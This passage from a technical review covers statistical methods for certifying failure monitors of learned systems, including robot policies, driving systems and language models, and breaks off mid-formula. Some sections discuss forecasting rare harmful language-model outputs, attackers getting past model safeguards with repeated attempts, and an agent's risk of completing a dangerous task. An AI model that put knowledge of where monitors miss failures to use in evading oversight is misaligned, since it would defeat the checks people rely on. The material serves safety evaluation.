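#### New tasks and new policies

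ReAP performed about as poorly as SAFE on new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained several monitors on seven simulated tasks and tested them on three others, using runs of the new tasks to set the thresholds. Balanced accuracy was 68% for ReAP, 66% for RND and 65% for SAFE, and ReAP's accuracy varied by about seven points between repeated trainings.

Monitors transferred better to another policy on the same tasks. A ReAP monitor trained on OpenVLA reached 82% on π₀, compared with 87% for one trained on π₀ itself. A monitor trained on π₀ reached 68% on OpenVLA, compared with 77% for one trained on OpenVLA. ReAP uses only images and planned movements, so it can monitor a new policy without access to the policy's internal features. An engineer who updates a robot's policy may therefore still get some use from old runs if the tasks stay the same.

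### Predicting which questions a language model will get wrong

For a language model, a run can be a single question or a longer task in which the model acts as an agent, for example by searching the web and editing files. Questions with known answers take little compute to run and are easy to grade. But developers release new models often, and it is unclear how far results from older models apply to each new one.

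An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. It is a behaviour model in the sense used so far, because it predicts from the question before there is an answer. A company could use it to send risky questions to a person or to a stronger model. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) proposed an assessor that needs only a small test of each new model.

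1. They start with graded answers from a set of existing language models, question by question.
2. From these questions they select a small reference set.
3. They train the assessor on pairs of a model and a question. Its inputs are the features of the question, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and the model's results on the reference set.
4. They give a new language model only the reference questions. The assessor combines those results with the features of any other question to predict whether the new model will answer it correctly.

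The assessor uses the reference results as a profile of the model. If earlier models with similar profiles usually got long calculations wrong, it predicts that the new model will too.

The "100" in the title is the number of questions the new model answers, but the assessor also needs the earlier models' answers. With 30 earlier models and 5,000 questions, for example, it would train on 150,000 graded answers. These are worth collecting only if they remain useful for many later models. Gu and colleagues similarly use failures on old tasks to reduce the number of runs needed on new ones.

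A hundred answers are enough for a rough measure of overall ability. If the new model gets 75% of such questions right, its score on a random set of 100 will be within about four points of that in two cases out of three. A hundred answers give much less information about rare errors, since a model that fails on 2% of questions makes only about two errors in 100. To predict which questions belong to that 2%, the assessor must rely almost entirely on the errors of earlier models, so it has no basis for predicting a weakness that none of them had.

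The reference questions also have to resemble the later ones. Results on short exam questions are little help in predicting whether a model will delete the wrong file during a two-hour task. For long tasks, even a reference set of 100 may require a lot of work, because each item takes far longer to run and its outcome may be hard to grade.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a language model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send it millions, so harmful behaviour that never occurs in the test may still occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this using a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to the prompt with that behaviour. The forecast uses the extreme quantiles of these probabilities, which are the values for the few worst prompts.

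Like the margins in the racing-car example, these probabilities show how close each prompt came to a harmful answer, even if none occurred.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an exact answer gives the probability of that answer, even if it is one in a billion. The probability of a broad behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions in any wording, is harder to measure because many different answers count. Earlier work by Wu and Hilton forecast the probability of one specific piece of text, and the 2025 paper extends forecasting to more general behaviours.

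The next table illustrates the idea with invented numbers. The first three rows come from a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, and the last two extend the pattern.

| Prompt | How rare such a prompt is | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100th worst in the test | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |
| 10th worst in the test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Worst in the test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
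| Forecast | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Forecast | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the probability becomes a hundred times higher. This is a power law:

forecast probability = worst probability in the test × (N ÷ n)^b,

where n is the number of test prompts, N is the number of prompts in use, and b is the slope, here 2. For 100,000 prompts in use, the formula gives 0.00001 × 100² = 0.1.

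Under this pattern, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 prompts is about 16%. Scaling up the average probability from the test would give about 0.16%, a hundred times less. That estimate is too low because the worst prompts in use are much more likely to produce a harmful answer than any in the test, and they account for nearly all of the risk.

The forecast is very sensitive to the slope. If engineers estimate the slope from the ten worst prompts, the standard error is about a third of the estimate. Over a hundredfold extrapolation, an error of that size changes the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 18 in either direction, so the 10% forecast could become 0.6% or close to 100%. Using the 100 worst prompts reduces the factor to about 2.5, but includes more ordinary prompts, which may follow a different pattern. Any power-law increase must also level off eventually,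 because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. If the test contains polite questions in English and users later paste in long documents in other languages, the worst test prompts may be little help in predicting the worst ones in use. Deliberate misuse is even harder to cover, because an attacker searches for prompts that cause failures instead of sending prompts at random. The 2025 paper cites earlier research in which the share of benchmark items that got past a model's safeguards grew predictably with the number of attempts. A forecast that covers attackers would therefore have to count attempts as well as prompts.

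### What carries over from vehicles and robots

Some warning signs apply to both robots and language models. Researchers had already trained small classifiers on the internal features of language models to detect made-up answers, and SAFE applies the same idea to robots. Comparing several of a language model's answers to one question resembles comparing several of a robot's plans for one movement.

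Other signs transferred less well. Gu and colleagues tested four measures, also used for language models, of how unsure a policy was about each piece of its output. In simulation, these scored between 54% and 62% on new tasks, where guessing gives 50%, so a policy can fail even when it is confident about every piece of its plan.

The search methods for vehicles are much harder to transfer to language models. They need a short list of physical parameters with known ranges, such as the four numbers that describe a raindrop. A prompt has no such list, because it can vary in topic, language, length, tone and everything that came earlier in the conversation. Engineers can list topics and styles and test every combination, but they cannot show that the list is complete.

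An embedding represents a prompt as numbers, but there are far too many of them for a sample of prompts to cover the space of possible values. If 1,200 prompts were spread evenly over only 100 of these numbers, neighbouring prompts would be about 93% of each number's range apart, compared with 17% for raindrops. Real prompts cluster in a small part of the space, so the actual gaps are smaller, but nobody knows the boundaries of that part beforehand. Two prompts can also have nearly the same embedding but opposite outcomes, for example when only one contains the word "not".

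Language models are easier to test than cars and robots in one way, because a developer with permission to use real prompts can replay them exactly without simulating the physical world. A random sample of these prompts shows what people send and, if someone grades the answers, how often the model fails. The sample goes out of date as users find new uses for the model. If the model is an agent, the developer still has to recreate the websites, files and programs it acts on.

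## How many failures it takes to certify a miss rate

Researchers tested many of the monitors described so far on a few dozen failures or fewer. A monitor that catches all of them may still miss other failures in use. How much a test proves depends on how many failures it includes and where they came from. In what follows, the alarm threshold is already fixed, and the test failures were not used to train the monitor or choose the threshold.

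### The zero-miss rule

If a monitor misses a share ε of all failures, it catches *n* randomly chosen failures in a row with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. With a miss rate of 5%, the probability of catching 30 in a row is 0.95^30 = 0.21. A perfect score on 30 failures therefore doesn't rule out a 5% miss rate, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*.

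To rule it out, engineers choose a small probability δ of certifying a monitor that is not good enough. They then need enough failures to make (1 − ε)^*n* no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − ε).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. For a miss rate of 5%, the formula gives 2.996 ÷ 0.0513 = 58.4, so the monitor has to catch all 59 of 59 failures. The rule of three, 3 ÷ ε, is a good approximation at this confidence.

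If the monitor misses one or two test failures, engineers can still certify it with a larger test. They need the probability of seeing so few misses to be at most δ. For one miss, the condition is

(1 − ε)^*n* + *n*ε(1 − ε)^(*n* − 1) ≤ δ.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of cases. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to certify trained agents that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. The table gives the number of test failures needed at 95% confidence. The last column gives the expected number of random runs needed to collect enough failures for a perfect score, if the learned system fails in 1% of runs.

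| Miss rate to certify | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Random runs, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 299,500 |

A good monitor is most likely to fail the smallest test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance of passing when it must catch all 59 failures, and an 87% chance when it may miss two of 124.

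Luo and colleagues give a much higher requirement for a fixed monitor, proportional to 1/ε². They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. Even with no misses, it requires

*n* ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²),

which is 600 failures for a 5% miss rate and about 15,000 for 1%. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as there would be at a miss rate of 50%. Near zero there is far less variation, so the exact calculation needs only 59 and 299. The method Luo and colleagues propose instead needs only about 1/ε failures, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

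### From failures to runs

The table assumes that 1% of runs fail. At that rate, collecting 59 failures takes about 5,900 runs, or 12 hours at the speed of Langford's simulated drives, about 500 an hour. Certifying a 0.1% miss rate would take 25 days at the same speed. If 0.1% of runs failed, the numbers of runs in the table would be ten times higher, so 59 failures would take about 59,000 runs.

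The 5,900 runs have only about an even chance of producing 59 failures. Engineers can keep simulating until they have 59 without weakening the result, as long as they base the decision to stop on the number of failures and not on how many the monitor caught.

Safe runs don't count towards the 59, because a monitor can only miss a failure if one happens. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of automatic checks on AI agents' work, the checks accepted no defective cases. An earlier version of the study calculated the highest plausible false-acceptance rate from all 271 test cases and got 1.4%. Only 209 of those cases were defective, so the study later corrected the figure to 1.8%.

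Testing the monitor separately saves runs only if engineers can collect failures faster than random runs produce them, without changing the mix of failures. If a system fails in 1% of runs and its monitor misses 5% of failures, one run in 2,000 ends in a missed failure. To certify that rate directly, engineers would need 5,990 runs without a missed failure, almost the same as the 5,900 random runs needed to collect 59 failures for a separate test of the monitor.

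Engineers can collect failures in fewer runs by excluding conditions in which the system provably cannot fail. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary programs. If a proof covers all but a share *w* of the cases in use, engineers need to sample only the rest, which cuts the number of runs by a factor of 1/*w*. Similarly, when testing a monitor, if engineers could prove that the system never fails in 90% of conditions, random runs in the other 10% would produce 59 failures in about 590 runs, with the same mix of failure types as on the road. For a large neural network, however, such proofs are rarely possible.

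### Why failures from a directed search do not count

The zero-miss rule assumes that the test failures are a random sample of the failures that occur in use. A directed search such as Enlil's does not produce such a sample.

In the invented raindrop example from earlier, large drops caused 90% of failures in use but only 60% of those in the archive. A monitor that misses 10% of large-drop failures and no others would have a miss rate of 6% on the archive and 9% in use. If it missed 10% of small-drop failures and no others, its miss rate would be 4% on the archive and 1% in use. The miss rate measured on the archive can therefore be too low or too high, and a larger archive with the same mix would not reduce the error.

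Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when a language model passes a safety test on one mix of prompts, the result sets no upper limit on its harm rate under another mix, because the second may consist almost entirely of prompts that hardly appear in the first. Anyone who applies the result to real use has to assume some link between the test prompts and the prompts the model will receive there.

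Failures found by a search are still useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses, since every miss is real. Random sampling within a single condition is also valid, but only for that condition. About one random raindrop in 22 seriously disrupted the detector on Waymo images, so collecting 59 failures would take about 1,300 runs. Those failures could certify the miss rate for failures caused by raindrops, provided that the raindrops the detector meets in use follow the same distribution as the sampled ones.

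#### Repeated frames from one failure

The test failures also have to be independent, so GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new random noise for every run. Ten frames from one failed drive are not ten independent failures, because a monitor that misses the first frame will probably miss the next.

Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ),

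where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. In the lane-keeping data of Sharifi and colleagues, about 150 windows with violations came from about 59 episodes, or 2.5 windows each. If the correlation were 0.5, the 150 windows would provide about as much evidence as 85 independent ones. The correction is approximate, and it is simpler to count each failed run once.

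### Trying many thresholds on one test set

Engineers often compare several thresholds and keep the one with the fewest false alarms. If they certify it on the same test failures, the 5% chance of error no longer holds. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this formula. Thresholds tested on the same failures give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

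The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, and the number of failures needed to certify a 5% miss rate rises from 59 to 117. Each additional threshold adds less, so testing 1,000 would take only 194 failures.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed sequence testing, a method that avoids most of this penalty. For a monitor, it works as follows.

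1. Before looking at the test failures, engineers put the thresholds in order, from the most cautious to the least.
2. They test the first threshold at the full 5% level.
3. If it passes, they test the next one, also at 5%.
4. They stop at the first threshold that fails the test, and may use any that passed.

The stopping rule keeps the chance of a false certificate at or below 5%. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true miss rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Later thresholds add no risk, because engineers test them only if this mistake has already happened.

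Suppose the test has 124 failures and the alarm sounds when the monitor's score exceeds the threshold. The monitor misses no failures at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, one at 0.15, two at 0.20 and three at 0.25. With 124 failures, the test allows up to two misses, so engineers can use 0.20. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds, it allows none, so the highest usable threshold is 0.10, which would probably cause more false alarms.

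This order suits thresholds because raising the threshold can only increase the number of misses. Different behaviour models have no such order. Engineers can first rank them on separate data, but the procedure may stop before it reaches the best model if the ranking is poor.

#### Checking the result as the test goes on

Repeated checks during a test cause a similar problem. Suppose engineers test a monitor on 59 failures, continue to 93 if it misses one, and continue to 124 if it misses two. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of certifying a monitor whose true miss rate is 5%, but the whole procedure has about a 9% chance of doing so.

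More frequent checks make this worse. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a study of how to certify updates to AI models, simulated streams of up to 20,000 cases with a true error rate of 2%, exactly the limit to be certified. Recalculating the Clopper–Pearson bound after every five cases and stopping as soon as it fell below the limit gave a false certificate in 33% of the streams. A single calculation at the end gave one in 4.4%. A test designed for continual checking gave one in 3.3%.

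### Training and certifying on the same data

A separate test set uses up failures that could have improved the monitor. PAC-Bayes bounds let engineers use the same data to train the monitor and certify its miss rate. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability over the choice of training data.

The method trains a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. Engineers fix a starting distribution, called the prior, before they look at the data, and training then changes it into a second one, the posterior. The bound is

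true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√*N* ÷ δ)) ÷ 2*N*),

where *N* is the number of training runs and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A network that has fitted itself closely to the data will have a low training error but usually a large KL, so it cannot get a good bound by memorizing examples.

With 10,000 runs and δ at 5%, the added term is 2 percentage points if the distribution has not moved, and 5.4 points if the KL divergence is 50. With 59 runs, the term is at least 22 points, so the method needs far more data than a simple test.

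#### The drone and grasping experiments

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of such bounds for failure predictors. The first system was a small drone that flew between obstacles using depth images. The predictor used the last four images and had to warn at least half a second before a collision, the time the drone needed to stop. One setting had randomly placed obstacles, and the other had some obstacles hidden behind others. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to train the posterior and calculate the bound.

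The second system was a robot arm that picked up mugs, and each stage used 5,000 environments. Farid and colleagues tested predictors for three versions of the arm's policy. The error rates in the table count misses and false alarms together, as a share of all runs.

| Setting | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on predictor's error | Error in simulation | Errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
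| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

In simulation, the bounds held in every setting and were within about three percentage points of the measured errors. There were too few hardware trials to check the bounds closely. For the middle policy, the observed error of 13.3% was slightly above the bound, but four errors in 30 trials are consistent with any true error rate from about 4% to 31%. In the drone trials with hidden obstacles, the predictor caught all nine failures, which by the zero-miss rule shows only that the miss rate is below 28%.

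#### Bounding misses when failures are rare

A monitor can have a low overall error yet never raise an alarm, and more data does not always fix this. Farid and colleagues give a simple example in which 12.5% of runs fail and the outcome depends partly on something the predictor cannot observe. In that example, a monitor that never raises an alarm has the lowest possible overall error, even with unlimited data.

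They therefore also derived separate bounds for misses and false alarms. The bound on misses divides the added term above by the failure rate, apart from a small safety correction, and includes another term for uncertainty about that rate. At a failure rate of 1%, keeping the divided term alone to 5 percentage points would take about 24 million training runs, even if KL were zero. A separate test could certify a 5% miss rate with about 5,900 runs if the monitor made no mistakes. Other PAC-Bayes theorems give tighter bounds when errors are rare, so the 24 million figure does not apply to PAC-Bayes methods in general.

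The best policy that Farid and colleagues tested succeeded about 87.5% of the time. They say that a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time may require a very large number of training samples unless engineers can make further assumptions. A separate random test is therefore the more practical way to certify the monitor for a system reliable enough to use on the road.

Later research has applied PAC-Bayes bounds mainly to the policies themselves. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes the growing use of these bounds since 2021 to certify and train robot policies. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies them to reinforcement learning. A bound on how often a policy fails does not show how many of those failures a monitor would catch.

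### What anyone can guarantee for a learned system

Bounds of this kind still allow some errors, and researchers disagree about whether that is safe enough. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods do not provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems with learned components need. Testing can find faults but cannot show that there are none, and proofs that a network never fails work only for networks much smaller than those used in industry. Even a complete proof about the network would leave uncertainty about the environment in which it operates.

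Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee for the network and a monitor together. The monitor groups recorded data into boxes of similar cases, some where the network was right and some where it was wrong. It accepts the network's output on a new case if the case falls in a box where the network was right, and rejects it if the case falls in a box where the network was wrong. Engineers would then bound the error within each box and the chance that a new case falls outside all of them. The researchers leave combining these two bounds to future work.

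Bounding each box separately could take a lot of data. By the zero-miss rule, showing that the error rate in one box is at most 5% takes 59 error-free cases. For the bounds on 100 boxes to all hold with the same confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises this to 149 cases per box, or 14,900 in all. Separate bounds would show where the monitor is weak, which a single overall miss rate can hide.

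Farid and colleagues show that provable bounds are possible for a complete robot controlled by a neural network, at least in simulation. But those bounds assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees for open, changing surroundings, where that assumption is hard to defend. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether a guarantee that depends on it is strong enough, and less about the mathematics.

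Testing alone is an impractical way to certify very low failure rates, even if the assumption holds. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, proposes combining tests with earlier evidence through conservative Bayesian inference, which is designed to avoid overly optimistic conclusions.

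As a simplified example, suppose earlier evidence makes engineers 90% sure that a monitor's miss rate is 1% and leaves a 10% chance that it is 10%. If the monitor then catches 20 failures out of 20, the probability of the higher rate falls to 1.6%. If the engineers had started from even odds, it would have fallen only to 13%. The smaller test is therefore enough only if the earlier evidence justifies their initial confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the tests must use the same version of the software. After an update to the object detector, engineers cannot assume that the 59 failures they collected before still occur or that the monitor would still catch them.

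Some researchers guarantee only the false-alarm rate. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes monitors that check a mathematical safety argument while a system runs. They are designed to keep false alarms below a guaranteed limit over the whole period of use, while experiments measure how accurately they raise alarms. The limit reduces needless interruptions but does not show how many dangerous situations the monitors miss.

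A certified miss rate applies to each failure separately, so the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of failures. A monitor with a miss rate of 5% has a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten independent failures. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, the risk that an AI agent completes a dangerous task after many attempts. In one example, an agent fails all ten trials at each of four steps. From these results, they can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the risk of the agent completing the task is at most 1% over as many as 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the test cannot verify.

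## Setting the alarm threshold from tens of failures

Certifying a finished monitor at a miss rate of 5% takes at least 59 failures, which is more than many projects have. Conformal prediction can set a threshold with a guarantee at the same miss rate from only 19 failures. It ranks past scores without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate, and whether it is enough depends on who relies on it.

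### Ranking the calibration failures

Engineers start with a trained behaviour model that gives each case a risk score. For raindrops, the score could be the sum of the probabilities that Langford's model assigns to its two failure categories. Engineers also need calibration failures, which they keep out of training. With 19 of these, they set the threshold as follows.

1. They run the behaviour model on each of the 19 failures and record its score.
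2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They set the threshold at the lowest score, say 0.31. From then on, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is 0.31 or higher.

The guarantee requires the next failure to be exchangeable with these 19, meaning that the order of the 20 cases carries no information. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The monitor misses the new failure only if its score is the lowest, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%.

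With *n* calibration failures and a target miss rate of ε, the threshold is the *j*-th lowest score, where

*j* = ε × (*n* + 1), rounded down.

If engineers set the threshold at the *j*-th lowest of *n* failure scores, the probability of missing the next failure is at most *j* ÷ (*n* + 1). With 39 failures and a 5% target, *j* can be at most 2, so they use the second-lowest score. With 18 failures, even the lowest score gives a bound above 5%, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the smallest useful number of calibration cases for a target of ε as (1 − ε) ÷ ε, which is 9 for 10%, 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

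With fewer failures, meeting the 5% guarantee means accepting many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a monitor uses only the order of the scores, then with *n* failures and a target of ε, its false-alarm rate must be at least 1 − (*n* + 1) × ε. With nine failures and a 5% target, at least half of all safe cases would set off an alarm.

As in certification, the failures must be a random sample of those that occur in use, so an archive like Enlil's is not suitable. For raindrops on Waymo images, collecting 19 failures would take about 420 random raindrops, while collecting 59 failures would take about 1,300.

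The number of safe cases in the collection doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on the failures. Engineers therefore don't need to know the failure rate, which they would need to correct a model's probabilities. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from their data, and the results hardly changed.

### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues claim that their version of the method needs as few as 1/ε failures, which is 20 for a 5% miss rate. Their algorithm rounds *j* up instead of down, so the miss rate can exceed the target by as much as 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). To compensate, they lower the target by that amount, which would be unnecessary if they rounded down. With 19 failures, this lowers a 5% target to zero, and their monitor would always raise an alarm. In practice they recommend about 1.5/ε failures, or 30 for a 5% target.

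They tested the method on a driver-warning system. An existing neural network, Trajectron++, predicted where other road users would move, and the monitor calculated how close they would come to the car. Road users along the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those equally far away to the side. A situation was unsafe if the actual distance, measured in the same way, fell below a set limit.

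The data came from two collections of recorded driving. One, nuScenes, has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the other, from the company Lyft, has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Luo and colleagues picked one trajectory at random from each scene, so no two cases came from the same drive. This gave them 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft.

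They repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits of the data. The average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit and within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. The unsafe situations were close approaches in recorded traffic, not crashes, so these figures don't show how many false alarms a collision monitor would raise.

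The second test used a robot gripper picking up simulated objects. A neural network estimated the probability that each grasp would succeed, and the monitor used this estimate as its score. With a 5% target, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and raised a false alarm for 11% of successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%.

#### Testing whether misses cluster

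An average miss rate of 5% could come from long periods without a miss followed by many misses together. Luo and colleagues looked for such clusters by measuring how much the miss rate varied across the 100 splits of the Lyft data. With a 4% target, the variance was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. They conclude that misses are not highly correlated.

The numbers are consistent with that conclusion. If each split had about 50 failures for calibration and 50 for testing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about four points. But the data contained only one trajectory per scene, so the test could not detect several misses within one drive. Random reshuffling also spreads similar scenes evenly between calibration and testing, whereas on the road a week of fog may follow calibration in clear weather.

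### What a weak score costs

Conformal calibration limits misses no matter how poor the behaviour model is. Luo and colleagues showed this by mixing random noise into the grasping score. The miss rate stayed within its limit at every noise level, but false alarms increased. When they replaced the score entirely with noise, the monitor flagged 90% to 95% of successful grasps. A random score is as likely to be high for a safe case as for a failure, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of failures also flags about 95% of safe cases.

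The next table covers the cases between these extremes. It assumes that the scores of failures and safe cases are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the threshold catches exactly 95% of failures.

| Gap between the average scores, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 0 | 95% |

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, found the same pattern with camera images from a simulated drone. A person watched 200 flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The researchers built monitors from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, comparing several ways to condense the images into shorter lists of numbers. The monitors' average miss rate stayed below the target with every method. Principal component analysis,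 a simple statistical method, gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large image model trained beforehand on other data.

A low miss rate after calibration is therefore no evidence that the behaviour model works well. Engineers have to judge it by its false-alarm rate, which they can measure on safe runs without using any failures.

With very few calibration failures, a single unusual one can also cause many false alarms. Suppose 18 of the 19 scores lie between 0.31 and 0.90, but one failure had no visible sign and scored 0.04. The threshold then drops to 0.04, and a large share of safe cases may exceed it. Engineers can't discard the unusual failure, because similar ones will occur in use. If they collect 39 failures and only one is this unusual, the second-lowest score sets the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is closer to normal.

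### Why one guarantee takes 19 failures and another takes 59

The 5% miss rate in conformal prediction is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. A team whose 19 failures include a hard case may set a low threshold and miss very few failures, while a team that happens to draw 19 easy cases may set the threshold too high and miss far more than 5%. A certificate applies to one particular monitor, so it has to allow for an unlucky draw.

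If the threshold is the lowest calibration score, the risk of an unlucky set is easy to calculate. Consider the score below which exactly 5% of all failures fall. The monitor misses more than 5% of failures only if its threshold is above that score, and this happens only if every calibration failure scored above it. Each one does so with a probability of 0.95. For *n* independent failures, the probability is therefore

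0.95^*n*,

which is 38% for 19 failures, 21% for 30 and 5% for 59. The zero-miss rule for certification uses the same formula, so the two results do not conflict. With 19 failures, the average miss rate is 5%, but more than a third of such monitors miss more than that. With 59 failures and the threshold at the lowest score, only one monitor in 20 does.

Collecting more failures does not reduce this risk under the usual conformal rule, because the rule also raises the threshold. With 59 failures, the rule sets the threshold at the third-lowest score, so two calibration failures fall below it. The table compares the two choices for independent failures. Each pair of figures gives the average miss rate and the chance that a particular monitor misses more than 5% of failures.

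| Calibration failures | Threshold at the lowest score | Usual rule for a 5% target | Score used by the usual rule | Miss rate that one monitor in 20 exceeds under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% / 38% | 5.0% / 38% | lowest | 14.6% |
| 30 | 3.2% / 21% | 3.2% / 21% | lowest | 9.5% |
| 59 | 1.7% / 5% | 5.0% / 43% | third-lowest | 10.3% |
| 99 | 1.0% / 0.6% | 5.0% / 44% | fifth-lowest | 9.0% |

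Under the usual rule, a larger calibration set mainly reduces how far a monitor's error rate can exceed the target when the calibration examples are unrepresentative. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes this with the beta distribution that the true error rate of a calibrated threshold follows. The standard guarantee fixes only the average of that distribution, and the tail shows how often a calibration set leads to an error rate well above the target.

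*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from engineering models that predict a range for an unknown value. The ranges are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. With 100 calibration cases, about 46% of calibration sets produce ranges that fall short of that target, and about 10% produce ranges that contain the true value less than 86% of the time.

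They propose choosing the threshold so that a particular predictor meets the target with a stated confidence. For a monitor with a target miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence, their method sets the threshold at the lowest score among 59 failures, the second-lowest among 93 or the third-lowest among 124. These numbers of failures match those in the certification table for zero, one and two misses. Two of the simpler formulas that Lindemann and colleagues list for this kind of guarantee would require more than 300 and more than 600 failures.

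With fewer than 59 failures, engineers can accept a weaker claim about their particular monitor. If they have 30 and set the threshold at the lowest score, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 9.5%, or 79% confident that it is below 5%.

A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. In the normal-distribution example with a gap of three standard deviations, a threshold that misses 5% of failures gives a false-alarm rate of 9%. A threshold set at the lowest of 59 failure scores misses 1.7% of failures on average, and a threshold with that miss rate would give a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

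### One driver and a fleet

Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee is enough for an individual driver. Most drivers will never have more than one collision, so it matters little to them whether misses cluster. They need the monitor to catch the one dangerous situation they meet, and the probability that it misses that situation is at most 5%. This figure already includes the chance that the calibration set was unlucky.

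A company that runs a large fleet is in a different position, because misses may occur together. Luo and colleagues trace this to correlated conditions, such as several dangerous situations in the same drive. Sharing a threshold has a similar effect, because if every car uses a threshold set from the same 19 failures, an unlucky calibration set raises the miss rate of the whole fleet.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 independent failures in a year. A monitor known to miss exactly 5% of failures would miss about 50 of them, and between 39 and 61 in nine years out of ten. With a threshold set from 19 calibration failures, the expected number is also 50, but the 90% range runs from about 3 to 146. The company and any regulator who has to approve its monitor therefore have good reason to want more calibration failures and a guarantee for that particular monitor.

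Luo and colleagues suggest that insurance could reduce the risk of many simultaneous misses. Insurance would cover the company's financial losses, but the collisions would still happen, and the insurer would face the same uncertainty as the fleet.

The average guarantee may also be too weak for a driver whose conditions differ from the average. Suppose that a fifth of all failures happen in rain, and that the monitor misses 21% of those but only 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is

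0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%,

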